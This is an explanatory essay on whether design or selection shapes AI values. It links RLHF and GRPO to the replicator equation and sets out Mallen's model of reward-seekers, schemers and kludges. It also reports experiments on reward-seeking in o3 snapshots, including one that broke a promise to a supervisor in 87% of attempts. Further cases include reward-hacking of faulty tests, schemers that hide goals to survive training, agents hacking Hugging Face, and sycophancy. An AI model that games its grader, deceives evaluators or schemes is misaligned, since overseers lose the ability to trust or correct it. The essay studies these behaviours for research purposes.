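# Design as selection: who chooses the values of AI systems

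## What design and selection mean, and why they are set against each other

The values of an AI system are the preferences it consistently shows in its behaviour, such as a chatbot's tendency to correct a user's mistakes rather than go along with them. Developers don't write these preferences into a language model line by line. They train the model on text and feedback, compare candidate versions, and release some and shelve others. Customers then use some of the released models far more than the rest. Researchers disagree about which part of this process matters most for the resulting values, and they often frame the disagreement as a choice between design and selection. Some argue that AI systems will have whatever values people give them, because people design them, while others argue that competition selects the systems, so they will have whatever values help them spread.

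Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, holds the first view. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and intelligence was one way to serve it. AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection", so they never needed to evolve the instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". LeCun has not softened this view since. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes LeCun on that year's incidents with rogue agents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed badly built sandboxes (the closed environments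 meant to contain such agents) and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, comes to the opposite conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that competing companies and armed forces will keep the AI systems that win, and that these systems will tend to propagate themselves at people's expense.

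Both positions treat design and selection as competing influences. LeCun and Zador hold that people are free to set a machine's goals because natural selection had no part in making it. Hendrycks tells two stories in which more selection means less design. In one, the intentions of a single trustworthy laboratory determine the character of nearly all advanced AI. In the other, grimmer story, many firms adapt and copy agents until the original designers' intentions no longer matter.

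A recent defence of LeCun's conclusion makes the opposition between design and selection hard to maintain. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) repeats that natural selection has not shaped AI to survive and reproduce, but also holds that users' demands select technologies for usefulness. Heylighen adds that machine learning has largely automated this selection, with feedback strengthening successful responses and weakening the others without waiting for the market to eliminate bad products. Because AI is selected throughout, the reassurance has to come from the criterion, the property by which a selector keeps or discards variants, and not from an absence of selection. Heylighen may be right that usefulness is a fairly safe criterion, though the same paper warns that it breeds sycophancy.

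Geoffrey Hinton, who shared LeCun's Turing Award, disputes the inference on different grounds. He told Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. On his account, an agent can reach this conclusion by reasoning about its task, without having evolved. The incident Hinton had cited in support is weak evidence, because the researchers had given the chatbot an email explaining how it might copy itself to another server. But his argument does not depend on the incident, and if it holds, the absence of natural selection guarantees much less than LeCun and Zador suppose.

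### Lewontin's three conditions

Selection, in its general sense, is a process in which some variants persist or spread more than others because of how they differ. Biologists usually take their account of when it produces evolution from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, whose summary Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions:

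1. Variation: individuals differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential propagation: the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too.

As long as Lewontin's conditions hold, the population will change. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. The conditions also don't specify why one kind does better, so the reason could be a drought or a farmer who controls which animals breed.

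Lewontin describes an experiment in which human choice and natural selection are hard to distinguish. Spiegelman and colleagues let RNA molecules replicate in a test tube with the enzyme and raw materials they needed. When the mixture contained a substance that inhibits copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. If the two types started in equal numbers and grew steadily, after 41 minutes with the inhibitor the mutant would be more than a thousand times as common as the ordinary type. Without the inhibitor, they would remain equally common. The experimenters chose the mixture rather than the molecules, and that choice determined which type would take over.

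Each condition could mean several things for AI models. The variants might be successive snapshots from one training run, rival products from different firms, or customised copies of a single published model. Hendrycks expects the variants to differ in their goals, models of the world and planning ability.

Hendrycks replaces heredity with a looser condition, "retention", which requires only that each generation resemble the one before. Developers meet it when they copy a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, or when they train a new model from scratch but reuse the old architecture, data and training environments.

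Differential propagation is the part of selection that is hardest to apply to AI models. An animal that thrives usually leaves descendants, but a model can run in millions of copies and leave no successor because its maker has dropped the line. A model that the public never sees can supply training data for several later ones. It is therefore unclear whether spreading means being widely used or contributing to later models. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats benchmark scores as the selection pressure, on the grounds that high scores bring deployment and funding, and that heavily used models gain more descendants. This is economically plausible, but the simulations use abstract distributions of beliefs, so they cannot show how strongly a benchmark score affects a real model's line of descent.

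The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reads a later version of Lewontin's summary as a conditional statement that if a trait varies, passes to offspring and affects how many offspring there are, it can be expected to evolve. Meeting these conditions does not determine the direction of change, which depends on what makes some variants spread. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) makes this point against Hendrycks. He agrees that AI systems satisfy all three conditions but replies that the conditions hold equally for deliberate selection and for blind selection, in which an environment selects without anyone choosing.

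The word "selection" would be useless if it covered everything that happens to a model. An engineer who rewrites a chatbot's standing instructions without comparing alternatives is changing one system, which isn't selection. A model that spreads only because its owner had spare computers is spreading by chance, not because of how it behaves. *Selection vs Control*, a post on the Alignment Forum, draws a related distinction between searching through a space of options and controlling something, as a thermostat controls the temperature of one room without comparing a range of rooms.

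### Intention at work in breeding

Charles Darwin began *The Origin of Species* (1859) with farm animals and pigeons, whose breeding clearly involves human purposes. He wrote that "nature gives successive variations; man adds them up". Breeders who practise what Darwin called methodical selection have a distinct object in view. Sheep breeders in Saxony put their merinos on a table and studied them like pictures, three times at intervals of months, marking and classing each animal so that only the very best would breed. Sir John Sebright used to say that he could produce any given feather in a pigeon in three years but needed six for the head and beak. These breeders had designs in the ordinary sense, but they could carry them out only by choosing which animals would have offspring.

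Darwin called a second kind of selection unconscious, and thought it more important for the argument of the book. A man who keeps pointers tries to get good dogs and breeds from the best of them. He has no wish to alter the breed, but over centuries it changes anyway. The clearest case is two flocks of Leicester sheep, whose owners, Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess, had both bred purely from Robert Bakewell's original stock for more than fifty years. The flocks became so different that they could have passed for separate varieties, which neither owner had expected or perhaps even wanted. Darwin thought that the first person to favour a pigeon with a rather full tail likewise had no idea that this would lead to fantails.

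Unconscious selection is hard to fit into any simple opposition between design and selection, because people choose by a criterion but nobody chooses the outcome. It also seems the closest of Darwin's categories to what happens when thousands of customers each pick the assistant they like best.

Darwin also saw that breeders could hardly select anything that was not visible from outside, which he thought helped to explain why domestic breeds differ so much in external features and so little in internal organs. Breeders could not create the variation they worked on either, so nobody would have tried to breed a fantail before seeing a pigeon whose tail was already a little odd.

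### Foresight, and generating and testing

Design combines foresight with what computer scientists call generate-and-test, a procedure that produces several alternatives, checks each against a requirement, and keeps those that pass. An engineer planning a bridge sketches some spans, calculates that two of them would buckle, and drops those two. Most of the discarded bridges are never built. Design might look like a different kind of activity from selection because the engineer does not have to wait for bridges to vary.

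The psychologist Donald Campbell called the mechanisms that do this sort of work in animals "vicarious selectors", meaning internal stand-ins for natural selection, and Heylighen adopts the term. An animal that spits out a bitter berry rejects it before the poison can kill the animal. A person who sees a thorn bush and imagines walking into it can reject the action even earlier, before feeling any pain. On this view, foresight is itself a form of selection that applies an imagined test to imagined options. The test can be wrong because it relies on a proxy, a stand-in for what matters. Sweetness is one such proxy, and some sweet fruit is poisonous. A designer's calculation and a developer's benchmark are proxies too.

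*Optimisation*, an essay on an online forum, describes two ways something can become good at achieving an outcome. In predictive optimisation, predictions about how to reach the outcome guide the behaviour, as when a hacker works out a way into a secure system. In selective optimisation, a process has kept the behaviour because it worked, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. The essay lists dog breeding as a mixture of the two.

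A predictor can keep pursuing its goal in new circumstances as long as its picture of the world remains accurate. Selected behaviour often goes wrong outside the conditions that shaped it. Evolution favoured appetites that kept people alive, but the same appetites now lead some people to eat enough ice cream to damage their hearts. Selected behaviour can also reliably produce a result without any intention to produce it. Rewarding certain actions in training therefore yields a model that takes such actions, but this alone is not evidence that the model wants reward.

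Readers of the essay asked whether prediction is just selection done internally, among hypotheses. One answer was that it may well be, but that a predictive optimiser has beliefs about the external world, which a merely selective one can lack. That seems right, and it means that foresight adds information about variants nobody has built yet.

Another reader doubted that the essay should have classed gradient descent as selection. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors, and the reader could find no pool of candidates in it, and no acceptance or rejection. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) suggests that the candidates could be the many patterns of parameters within a single large network. Training amplifies the patterns that help to reduce error, while the others shrink.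 Whether this reading is more than a metaphor depends on the mathematics of the parameter updates.

### What a designer can do that a blind process cannot

A designer still differs from a blind selection process such as a drought. A designer can predict that a variant will fail and not build it, examine a working product to see why it behaves as it does, and decide after seeing the results that the requirement was a mistake. A blind process acts only on the variants that exist and their success so far. It cannot keep an inferior variant for its future usefulness or reconsider its criterion.

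Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, builds part of this difference into a model. Biological mutation resembles a random walk, whereas in Harris's model current AI systems design their own descendants, moving along a directed tree of possible designs, while humans control the fitness function that allocates resources. This difference does not secure good values. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI system's success, selection will favour deception along with capability.

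Boudry places design and selection on a continuum. Variation can be random or directed, selection blind or guided, and construction bottom-up or top-down, so a process can be close to intelligent design in one respect and far from it in another. Boudry thinks that whether selection is guided matters most, because people who control which AI systems get copied can select against aggression, as they have with most dogs. There is disagreement about how long people will keep that control.

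In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasts them with language models, whose makers rely on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. By that standard, developers of language models today lack much of the designer's advantage. They are nearer to Sebright with his pigeons than to the engineer with her bridge, because they choose the data and the tests and then find out what they have got. Unlike Sebright, though, they can produce new variation on demand and, to some extent, examine a model's internals. The contrast between design and blind selection is therefore worth keeping as a matter of degree.

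### Four questions, and the main selector

People can design an AI system that competition also selects. When both happen, asking which one shaped the system is less useful than asking what varies, who keeps or discards the variants, by what criterion, and who can change that criterion.

In Spiegelman's test tube, RNA molecules varied in how fast they copied. Conditions in the mixture determined which molecules persisted, and the criterion was speed of copying in the presence of the inhibitor. The experimenters could change that criterion by leaving the inhibitor out. Selection in a drought might work in much the same way, except that nobody can change the criterion. Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hendrycks is about who can set the criteria for AI systems. LeCun's confidence requires that people can go on setting them, while Hendrycks expects competition to take that power away.

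A selector is any person, institution, rule or environment that determines which variants persist. A model often has several selectors, because many parties handle it. The main selector is the one whose criterion explains most of why some variants persist and others don't.

Suppose a company has 100 variants of a chatbot, 50 candid and 50 flattering. The developers prefer candour, so they keep 60% of the candid variants and 40% of the flattering ones, which leaves 30 and 20. The company releases all of these to the public, and users spread each flattering variant three times as much as each candid one. There are now 60 copies of flattering variants for every 30 of candid ones. The developers reduced the flattering share from 50% to 40%, and users then raised it to about 67%.

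The developers favoured candour by a factor of 60/40, or 1.5, and the users favoured flattery by a factor of 3. Starting from equal numbers, the ratio of flattering to candid copies is therefore 3 divided by 1.5, or 2 to 1. The users are the main selector, even though the developers acted first, acted deliberately and discarded half of their variants. Discarding half of the variants does not by itself change the mix, since the developers could have discarded half of each kind.

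The developers could reverse the result by selecting more strictly. To cancel out the users' preference, they would have to keep candid variants at three times the rate of flattering ones. If they kept 90% of the candid variants and 10% of the flattering ones, a factor of 9, candid variants would end up with three quarters of the copies. The number of rounds of selection also matters. Suppose the developers favour candour by a factor of 3 once, before release, and users favour flattery by a factor of 1.5 every month. After three months the users' preference has compounded to about 3.4, which outweighs the developers' preference even though the users selected less strictly each month.

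The main selector can also differ from trait to trait. The users who decide how much a chatbot flatters may have no influence on whether it helps with weapons, if the developers discard every variant that does. The tally also doesn't show where a selection criterion comes from. If the developers learned what users like and started discarding the candid variants themselves before release, they would count as the main selector, even though their criterion comes from their customers and they might lose those customers if they changed it.

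## Training updates: how reward reweights a model's behaviour

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. It can then produce many different replies to any question, each with some probability. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies and a grader, which can be a simple program or another model, gives each one a score called the reward. The training software then changes the model so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. Developers choose the tasks and the grader, but not how the model's parameters change to increase the reward. Whether this is selection, and by whose criterion, depends on what happens in a single update.

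### One update, step by step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common training method. *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a university lecture on building reasoning models, describes how it works on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts the same problem 16 to 64 times, and a checker gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each incorrect one 0. An attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

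Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has −0.58. An attempt is reinforced only if it does better than the model's average on the same problem. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the problem, so Lewontin's first condition, variation, applies literally here.

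### From the gradient to the replicator equation

The mathematics is simplest for a model with a fixed list of possible answers to one prompt. Each answer i has a number z_i, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If answer i earns reward r_i, the average reward is r̄ = Σ_j p_j r_j. Training tries to raise r̄, so it needs to know how r̄ responds to each logit. Raising z_i a little increases p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and reduces every other p_j at the rate p_i p_j. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the ordinary gradient:

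∂r̄/∂z_i = p_i r_i − p_i Σ_j p_j r_j = p_i(r_i − r̄)

Answers gain probability if they score above average and lose it if they score below. The factor p_i, which reflects how often an answer comes up, is there because the grader can reward only answers the model produces. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in about one sample in a hundred.

The natural gradient is a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, and not by how much it changes the logits. To find it, one multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix called the Fisher information. For a softmax policy, this matrix turns any list of numbers v_i into p_i(v_i − v̄), where v̄ is their average weighted by the probabilities. The ordinary gradient already has that form, with v_i = r_i, so undoing the matrix leaves just the rewards. (Adding the same constant to every logit makes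 no difference to the probabilities, so it can be ignored.) Under the natural gradient, then, each logit rises at a rate equal to its reward, and the probabilities change as follows:

dp_i/dt = p_i(r_i − r̄)

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary theory. In it, p_i is the share of a population of type i, r_i is the type's fitness, and each type grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its fitness is above or below the average. The match is well known in biology. Stillwell (2026), in *A finite-population bound on the selection limit*, credits Akin and Shahshahani with showing that selection on frequencies is a gradient flow of mean fitness, with distance measured by the Fisher information.

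The choice of gradient matters in practice. For example, users might ask a chatbot for its opinion of their business plans. At first, it gives candid answers 60% of the time, gives flattering ones 30% of the time and refuses to comment 10% of the time. The grader gives these answers rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the average reward is 1.2. The last two columns show each answer's initial growth rate as a proportion of its current share.

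| Answer | Starting share | Reward | Reward minus average | Growth, ordinary gradient | Growth, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 60% | 1 | −0.2 | −0.11 | −0.2 |
| Flattering | 30% | 2 | +0.8 | +0.25 | +0.8 |
| Refusing | 10% | 0 | −1.2 | −0.11 | −1.2 |

The grader scores refusals much lower than candid answers, and under the natural gradient refusals decline six times as fast. Under the ordinary gradient the two decline at the same rate, because refusals are rare and the updates seldom affect them. For the same reason, an excellent but rare answer spreads slowly under the ordinary gradient, whereas in the replicator equation rarity does not reduce its growth rate.

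The replicator equation also implies that the total share of answers with a given trait rises at a rate equal to the covariance between having the trait and earning reward. This holds even if the grader can't detect the trait. If longer answers tend to be more accurate, training with a grader that checks only accuracy will still make answers longer.

### RLHF and the pull of the starting model

No checker can verify that advice is tactful or that a poem is good. To train for these qualities, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot on the reward model's scores. OpenAI has also used ratings from ordinary users, including for GPT-4o.

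A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a chatbot trained too hard to raise its scores can end up producing nonsense that scores well. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training aims to maximise the average reward minus β times the average of log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) over the chatbot's answers y, where p(y) and p_ref(y) are the probabilities that the chatbot and the starting model assign to y. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and a larger β penalises drift more heavily.

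At the optimum, no transfer of probability from one answer to another can improve the total. This requires r(y) − β log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives the formula:

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Each answer's starting share is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%. With β = 1, the chatbot's candid answers go from 0.6 to 0.6 × 2.72 = 1.63, its flattering answers go from 0.3 to 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22, and its refusals stay at 0.1. After rescaling, about 41% of answers are candid, 56% are flattering and 3% are refusals.

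Before the update, the chatbot was candid twice as often as it was flattering. Now it flatters more than half the time. Candid answers earned a positive reward but became less common because flattering ones earned more. The strength of this effect depends on β, which the developers set. At β = 2, 52% of answers would be candid and 43% flattering, while at β = 0.5, 78% would be flattering. Candid and flattering answers would be equally common at a β of about 1.44.

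If rewards stay fixed, a population that follows the replicator equation for a time t ends up with shares proportional to p_i(0) exp(r_i t). The RLHF optimum is therefore exactly the distribution that replicator dynamics without a penalty would reach at time 1/β, so in this simple setting penalising drift has the same effect as stopping selection early.

The formula has two consequences for values. An answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however highly the grader would have scored it. If two answers earn the same reward, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities as pretraining set it. Both consequences hold exactly only for a model that can adjust each answer independently and is trained to the optimum, and real models meet neither condition.

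### The behavioral selection model

However, the same answer can have different causes. A chatbot might give a candid answer because it tends to tell the truth or because it predicts that a grader will like candour, and a formula about answers doesn't distinguish between the two. The researcher Alex Mallen tried to extend the argument to these causes in the behavioral selection model, published in December 2025. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, "a computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions", such as a circuit that makes a robot reach for trash when it sees it. Betley (2026) has since adopted the term in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, arguing that alignment research needs a vocabulary closer to what training changes.

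A cognitive pattern has influence to the extent that the model would act differently without it. In principle, researchers could measure this by disabling the pattern and comparing the probabilities of the model's actions before and after. Mallen's central claim is that a pattern gains influence when it causes behaviour that gets it selected. Reinforcement learning selects patterns by strengthening whatever circuits contributed to a rewarded action.

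Mallen calls a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to some outcome. The term is deliberately broad, so even a tendency to close every bracket in a program would count. To work out which motivations training will favour, Mallen draws a graph of the causes and effects of being selected. In the simplest version, a coding agent earns reward by passing test cases and by scoring well with a reward model. More reward gives a pattern more influence, which it keeps when the model is deployed. Mallen then asks whether a competent agent pursuing each candidate motivation would also bring about its own selection. Three kinds of motivation do this as well as possible.

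Fitness-seekers pursue selection itself, or a close cause of it. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker, which takes whichever action it expects the grader to reward. Another kind acts to keep its influence, and would turn down a reward if accepting it would lead the developers to retrain the model.

Schemers want something that their selection would make possible. The standard example is an AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and earns reward in training so that it will survive with that goal intact and be able to make them. During training it may look just like a reward-seeker. Mallen expects it to seek power after training, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. But a schemer that mistakes a test for a real opportunity to act will reveal its scheming, and training may then remove it.

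Kludges are bundles of narrower motivations, each useful in some contexts. A coding agent might be motivated to pass tests when there are tests, and to write in the style the reward model scores highly when there aren't. With the right mix, a kludge can earn as much reward as a single-minded reward-seeker. Some of its parts may be fixed habits with no goal. Mallen thinks varied training makes very piecemeal kludges less likely, because their narrow motivations don't help in an unfamiliar environment where a general motivation would already earn reward.

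The motivation the developers intended is missing from this list because graders make mistakes. Suppose a test case requires a function to return 5 when the correct answer is 6. An agent that tries to do what the developers want will write correct code and fail, while a reward-seeker will write a special case that returns 5 and pass. Each faulty test strengthens the wrong motivation a little. Developers can look for such tests and repair them, or they can use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that it may pass the tests by any means. Exploiting a faulty test is then no longer disobedience, so it doesn't weaken the habit of following instructions.

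None of this means that the fittest motivation will win. Mallen groups everything else that affects a pattern's chances under the heading of priors, which play much the same part as p_ref in the RLHF formula. Many current models probably finish training without taking up exploits that would have paid, because they never tried them. Some other considerations:

- A general motivation may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of habits.
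- A vast number of different long-term goals would all lead to scheming, so schemers may be likely simply because there are so many possible ones.
- Reasoning from a distant goal back to the reward takes time, which favours more direct motivations.
- Pretraining text, and documents describing how the assistant should behave, may give the intended motivation a head start.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* focuses on the model's state just before heavy reinforcement learning begins. One of its main ideas is that training tends to strengthen behaviours that are already common. The factor p_i in the ordinary gradient, which is the probability of behaviour i, gives one reason to expect this, because behaviours the model already produces often get more feedback.

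It also supports an objection that Mallen partly concedes. If graders catch and penalise an agent's first clumsy exploits, the agent may stop trying exploits, including subtle ones that would have earned more reward. Its final motivations would depend on the order of events, so a list of the fittest motivations would predict them poorly. Mallen's simplest graph also leaves out the developers, who test models before release and can drop those they dislike.

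### Is a parameter update really selection?

GRPO has a pool of candidates, the 16 to 64 attempts at a problem, so the objection that gradient descent has no such pool is weaker for reinforcement learning than it first appears. The attempts differ, and the grader's comparison of them determines which sort the model will make more often. There are no separate organisms, though, since one model makes all the attempts and one model remains afterwards.

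The mathematics of selection depends little on having separate organisms. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) starts from an infinite population in which each individual favours one of several options. Individuals meet at random, and each switches to the other's option with a probability equal to that option's reward. Option a gains followers from option b at the rate p_a p_b r_a and loses them to b at p_a p_b r_b. Summing the net gain over all the other options gives the replicator equation, although no individual is born or dies.

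On average, a single learner can follow the same equation as a crowd of imitators. Under Cross learning, a learner that picks an option and receives a reward r, between 0 and 1, moves a fraction r of the way towards always picking that option. The probability of picking option i, p_i, therefore rises by r_i(1 − p_i) when the learner picks i and falls by r_j p_i when it picks another option j. The average change in p_i is p_i(r_i − r̄).

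For small changes, gradient descent and evolution move in the same direction on average. This weakens another objection to comparing them, that gradient descent computes its direction while evolution has to find one by trial and error. Suppose small random mutations arise in a population one at a time, and the population is more likely to adopt a mutation the greater its advantage. Mutations are equally common in every direction, but those that increase fitness are adopted more often, so the average adopted change points along the fitness gradient. The argument assumes that mutations are small and fitness varies smoothly, that the population doesn't split into species, and that a variant's fitness doesn't depend on how common the others are. Even then, the size and randomness of the steps differ from those in ordinary training.

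In biology, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, treat selection as a learning process by which a population acquires information about its environment. They use tools from computational learning theory to derive limits on how efficiently it can do so, and check those limits against experiments with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

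People sometimes read too much into these results. The replicator derivation requires a fixed list of answers with fixed rewards, a separate logit for each answer, and very small steps along the natural gradient. A real network uses the same parameters for many purposes, so rewarding flattery about business plans may also increase flattery about poems, an effect the replicator equation doesn't include. The equation fits cognitive patterns even less well, because they don't compete for shares of a fixed total. Two patterns can grow together, or one can be useless without the other.

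So reinforcement learning selects among answers in a fairly strict sense. It is reasonable to extend this claim to motivations, but the equation doesn't prove it. Pretraining is harder to call selection, because the text supplies the correct next word and the model produces no attempts that could be compared. Pretraining counts as selection only if we treat patterns of parameters inside the network as the candidates.

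Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI with current methods would probably kill everyone, accept part of the comparison between natural selection and gradient descent. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". But they don't expect the two to produce similar minds. Natural selection can shape a brain only through a genome of 3 billion bases, or about 750 megabytes, and it adds only a handful of bits of information per generation. Gradient descent calculates, for each batch of text, how a small change in each of billions of parameters would have affected the model's predictions.

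Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent is less likely than natural selection to produce a mind that cares about honesty. Our ancestors did better if they looked honest, and a genome has no room for a complete guide to lying, so genes that made people care about honesty were a compact way to make them look honest. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns in a model, so it depends less on this shortcut. The two conclude that training AI systems in a simulated hunter-gatherer tribe would not give them human values. They acknowledge that gradient descent somewhat favours simple solutions, and that natural selection can sometimes find deeper tricks because it can change how an organism is built, while gradient descent only adjusts a model within a fixed design.

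Their argument about storage seems right as far as it goes, but a network with room for a guide to lying also has room for a detailed account of what its developers want. People who are more hopeful about training make this point when they compare training to selective breeding instead of wild evolution. Developers choose the text, tasks and rewards, much as breeders decide which animals mate and how they live. Dogs adapted to the homes and jobs that people gave them, and many breeds hardly ever attack a person unprovoked. Developers even have some advantages over breeders. They don't have to wait for useful traits to appear by chance, because gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, and a language model can describe what people want from a companion in more detail than any dog genome could encode.

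A model that seeks reward needs to be able to describe what people want, even if it doesn't want the same things. The comparison with breeding is reassuring only if developers reward the trait they want. Usually they can reward only what the grader detects, much as Darwin's breeders could select only for traits they could see from the outside.

### When the grader and the developer disagree

A model can exploit a grader without knowing that it has one. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking (taking actions that the designers didn't intend but that earn high reward) from reward-seeking (working out what would earn high reward and acting on it). In one famous case of reward-hacking, an AI system playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. Conversely, a model might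 consider rigging its tests but write honest code because it predicts that a grader would notice. That model is seeking reward without reward-hacking, and it behaves as the developers hoped.

Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that shares its developers' aims, because both do the same things as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style and some other party prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If each copy then writes code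 in the style its documents say the grader prefers, the model gives more weight to the grader's preferences than to the other party's.

The other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law. The researchers chose style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, so that a model would have no independent reason to prefer either option. They taught the preferences through documents because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a stated preference this way and submitted the code that users would prefer.

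An early version of the method, which taught the model about one party at a time, had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Using two parties with conflicting preferences removed this ambiguity. The researchers then checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short coding tasks, it identified the right party each time.

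They applied it to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the snapshots are not the o3 that the public used. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set parties other than the grader against each other, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

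To test honesty, the researchers gave two copies of the model a task that required breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while the leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
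|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the 9% condition, the late snapshot kept its promise nearly every time, although it had learned that OpenAI's leadership would rather it finished the task. This result is as informative as the 87%, because the snapshot's honesty seems to have depended on what it thought the grader wanted. The absolute rates need to be read with some care, because documents that keep mentioning honesty may make any model more honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that this is why both early copies broke their promises less often than the same snapshot had before it read any documents. The difference between the copies is less affected by this problem.

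In a separate experiment, the researchers tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. On average, the unmodified model shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points, while a version trained to reward-hack shifted by 86. Learning to exploit particular graders seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general.

The RLHF formula helps to explain what might have happened to o3. If following the grader and following the developers had always earned the same reward, selection would not have changed the ratio between them. The rise in reward-seeking therefore suggests that following the grader sometimes earned more reward in training. A small difference could have been enough. Suppose a grader-following tendency starts with a share of 1% and, under replicator dynamics, has an advantage of 0.01 per step over its only rival. After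 500 steps, its odds have grown by a factor of about 148, and its share is 60%. Højmark and colleagues offer a different explanation, which may also be true: paying attention to the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments, so longer training gives a model more chances to find it.

These findings come from one company's model and may not hold for others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, so it carries less weight than the original, but it is evidence that such training does not automatically produce reward-seeking. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, too, the outcome depends on the starting model and the training pipeline.

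Researchers would like to predict which traits a training pipeline will produce. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues, some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduce a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait and not just its symptoms. The covariance rule for traits is the simplest related account, because it gives the total pressure on a trait but not where in training that pressure comes from.

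Reward-seeking may be hard to train away. When a model has learned the wrong lesson from a narrow set of tasks, developers usually add more varied ones, including some where the wrong lesson earns less reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not work on a reward-seeker. If the model correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it earns full reward on the new tasks too, so those tasks may do nothing to discourage reward-seeking.

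A more hopeful result came in June 2026, when OpenAI described training a model mostly on standard reinforcement-learning data, with a small fraction that rewarded beneficial traits its researchers had chosen. The model's behaviour improved well beyond the situations in that data. A grader that rewards what the developers want can therefore have a broad effect, even when most of the training is about something else. The result doesn't show whether the model acquired the traits or learned that graders reward them, since both would raise its scores. Giving two copies of the model documents that make opposite claims about its grader would be a good way to find out.

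## Choosing which candidate model to release: leaderboards and safety tests

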